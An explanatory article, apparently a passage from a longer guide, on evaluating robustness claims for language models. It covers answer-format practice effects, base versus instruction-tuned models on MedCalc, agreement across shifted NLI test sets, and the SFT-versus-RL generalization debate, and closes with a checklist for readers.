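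Another experiment separates the effect of practice with a question format from the effect of leaked test items. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by which answer text the model considers most probable. Scored this way, newer models had no clear advantage. Listing the options and asking the model to pick one, as MMLU does, gave the newer models a lead of about 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorization can't easily explain the difference. Conversely, scoring MMLU by answer text cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

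So much fine-tuning could erase real differences between models along with differences due to practice. The check shows that equal training removes an artificial advantage, but not that it preserves a genuine one. Scores still rose steadily with pretraining compute after the adjustment, however, so it did not erase every difference. The choice of learning rate could also have affected the result, because the researchers lowered it for several newer models whose scores had fallen after fine-tuning. Choosing the best of five rates for every newer model left the MMLU gap at 0.5 points. The result covers only models from 2024 and earlier, compared at equal compute, so it doesn't show that later models are no better.

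For the spreadsheet team, equal practice would mean fine-tuning its model and each competitor on the same sample of accountants' requests before testing them. If the model's advantage disappears, it was probably better prepared for this kind of task. But fine-tuning changes the claim being tested, and a user who needs a model to handle unfamiliar requests today cares about the score without it, so a paper should report both scores.

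### Comparing a tuned model with its base

A tuned model can score several points below its base model, as on MedCalc, the benchmark of medical calculations. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compares eight pairs of models on this benchmark, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Without worked examples, the base model has the higher overall score in six pairs. The base version of Llama 3 70B scores 51.7% and the tuned version 44.9%, and for Kimi K2 the scores are 76.2% and 70.1%. The recovery with eight worked examples described earlier was on GSM8K. On MedCalc, the base model still leads in seven of the eight pairs with one worked example.

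Pass@20 counts an item as solved if any of 20 attempts is right, but the base and tuned models made their attempts differently. The base models started each attempt with a different first token, which produced varied answers. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes attempts nearly identical. If a model has a 10% chance of solving an item, 20 independent attempts will solve it 88% of the time, while 20 identical ones will solve it 10% of the time. The tuned models also had to put their answers into a fixed data format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. The paper acknowledges that it did not try the same sampling method on both groups.

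Some of the numbers look wrong. The base versions of Llama 3 3B and SmolLM 3B, two unrelated models, have identical scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories. The base version of Qwen3 8B without examples has the same scores in every category as the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B with one example. On GSM8K without examples, the tuned Qwen3 0.6B scores 85%, while the tuned Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scores 68%. A fault in prompting or answer extraction is more likely to explain this gap than a real difference in arithmetic ability.

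The results therefore don't establish that instruction tuning makes models less robust. A fair comparison would still include the base model, but it would use the same sampling and answer extraction for both groups. It would also compare the effect of tuning on shifted and unshifted benchmarks. If tuning adds 20 points on mathematics and none on medical calculations, the gain didn't carry over, but the model didn't get worse at medical calculations.

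### Whether shifted test sets agree

Most studies of robustness use only one shifted test set per task. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a good result on one shifted test set predicts good results on others. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because it has unusually many independent test sets. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters on one of two datasets and tracked accuracy on seven others throughout training.

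Scores on all the test sets tend to rise together as a model learns the task, so correlating the raw scores would be misleading. For each test set, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the shifted score from the score on the training distribution, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual score at each checkpoint. This difference is effective robustness, measured across checkpoints instead of models. A checkpoint with a predicted score of 60% and an actual score of 64% has a difference of +4 points. The researchers then correlated these differences between pairs of test sets.

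The correlations between test sets followed no general pattern. Scores on the same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show more agreement. Raw scores also varied widely. OPT with 30 billion parameters, trained on one of the datasets, scored 86.0% on one shifted test set and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

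Scores near chance weaken the evidence. On three of the seven shifted test sets, every OPT model stayed within about 4 points of 50%, so differences from a prediction are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. The larger OLMo 2 model scored between 65% and 74% on the same three sets, so the lack of a pattern in its results is more informative. The correlations also compare checkpoints of a single training run. The best checkpoint could differ between two test sets even if, of two quite different models, the same one was more robust on both.

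The study covers a single classification task, so its correlations can't be assumed to hold for chat or code. Its practical conclusion is still sound, because nothing in the results justifies using one shifted test set in place of several. For the spreadsheet model, a good score on accountants' requests is weak evidence that it will do well on engineers' requests.

### A worked dispute: does fine-tuning memorize?

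*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares further supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, each with a rule that changes between training and testing. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the commands change from compass directions to "left" and "right". The prompt always states the current rule, so a given full prompt has the same correct answer in training and testing, which makes this prompt shift.

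Both methods started from the same checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which already had some SFT, and used equal compute.

| Score in % under the changed rule | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

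Scores rose with RL and fell with SFT in every case. The same happened when the images changed but the rules did not, for example when a model trained on routes in New York had to navigate in other cities.

The collapse under SFT is much larger than most of the gains from RL. In the card game, RL added only 3 or 4 points, and the gain depended on how often a checking program let the model revise its answer. With the same compute, RL added 6.0 points when the model got ten checks and 0.5 when it got one. RL also failed without SFT beforehand, because the base model's answers were too disorganized to earn rewards, and it could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much SFT.

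The 1.3% in the navigation task is lower than a model would score by picking at random among a handful of permitted commands. This suggests that the SFT model was not attempting the task under the new rule.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* by training Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with fixed instructions and answers only, both models scored 0% in Sokoban when the prompt renamed the commands from words to numbers. The researchers then gave the models the new instructions but marked their answers by the old ones, and success returned to 93% for Qwen and 90% for Llama. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. Llama did the same in the card game, but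 Qwen, which scored only 1% there under the old rule, did not.

The proposed remedy is to vary the instructions in training, for instance by giving the four commands new random names in every example, and to train on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that lead up to the answer. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model.

| Training (success in %) | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, face cards count 5 | Cards, face cards count 11, 12, 13 |
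|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, reasoning traces | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, reasoning traces, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

SFT with both changes did better than RL on every test shown here. RL did better in only one comparison, not shown here, in which the Llama model had to use five cards instead of four.

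Lin, Sang and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but the results in the last column contradict this for the card game. Under the same changed rule as in the original study, varied prompts alone raised success only from 6% to 7%. That rule requires the model both to follow a new instruction and to calculate with numbers above 10, which never occurred in standard training. When face cards count as 5, only the instruction changes, and varied prompts raised success from 23% to 71%. The model needed reasoning traces to cope with the larger numbers. The graded tests reveal this difference between the two changes, which a single shifted test set would have hidden.

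The comparison with RL is less secure. The reasoning traces were correct solutions from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same task. This usefully shows that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but not that RL was unnecessary. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by an average that included the shifted tests, which favours methods whose scores rise briefly and then collapse, as they did for answer-only SFT. The RL baseline was sometimes poor; for example, the Llama model reached only 43% in Sokoban even without a shift. The researchers report no RL run with varied prompts, so part of SFT's advantage may come from the prompts.

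Later papers have mostly made the disagreement more specific. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the earlier studies differ in their use of long reasoning traces, length of training and starting model. Many of them also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is a different question from whether it generalizes new ones. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues addressed the amount of data. RL samples many answers during training, so they gave SFT a matching number. With the same number of correct answers, SFT generalized much better than before, and with the same total sampling budget it did as well as RL. Adding a careful mixture of data sources put SFT ahead. Their experiments used only Qwen models.

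Other papers still treat the gap between RL and SFT as real. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) starts from RL's advantage in models that process images and text, and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that some methods seemed to beat ordinary SFT followed by RL only because of bugs in the training software. Once the bugs were fixed, ordinary SFT followed by RL did best.

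The evidence supports the 2025 slogan well for SFT on bare answers with a fixed prompt, but not as a general statement about the two methods, because the outcome changes with the prompts, the reasoning traces and the number of sampled answers. A more decisive experiment would train models with both methods on fixed and varied prompts, take the traces from a model that had no RL training on the task, and choose checkpoints using only unshifted data.

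### A checklist for readers

| Question to ask of a robustness claim | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Does the claim concern equal scores, a smaller loss than other models, or a smaller loss than before? | The evidence supports a different one of these |
| How large is the shift, and what is the random-split baseline? | The authors assumed the shift or described it only in words |
| Is the correct answer still the same? | The benchmark has standards that the prompt does not state |
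| Does the test change one thing at a time? | A new rule, new topics and harder items arrive together |
| What does a matched-training control score? | Harder items could explain the whole drop |
| What does the base model score? | It is missing, or it had different sampling, prompts or grading |
| Did the compared models have equal practice on this type of task? | The advantage disappears when the answer format changes |
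| Is the shifted score higher than the unshifted score predicts? | The model improved equally on both |
| How much of the drop remains within categories? | The authors chose the categories after seeing the results |
| Is the difference large compared with its paired standard error? | Items share templates, or a claim about a method rests on one training run |
| How did the authors choose the checkpoint, grader and test sets? | They used scores from the shifted tests |
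| Do several shifted test sets agree? | There is only one, or the models score near chance |
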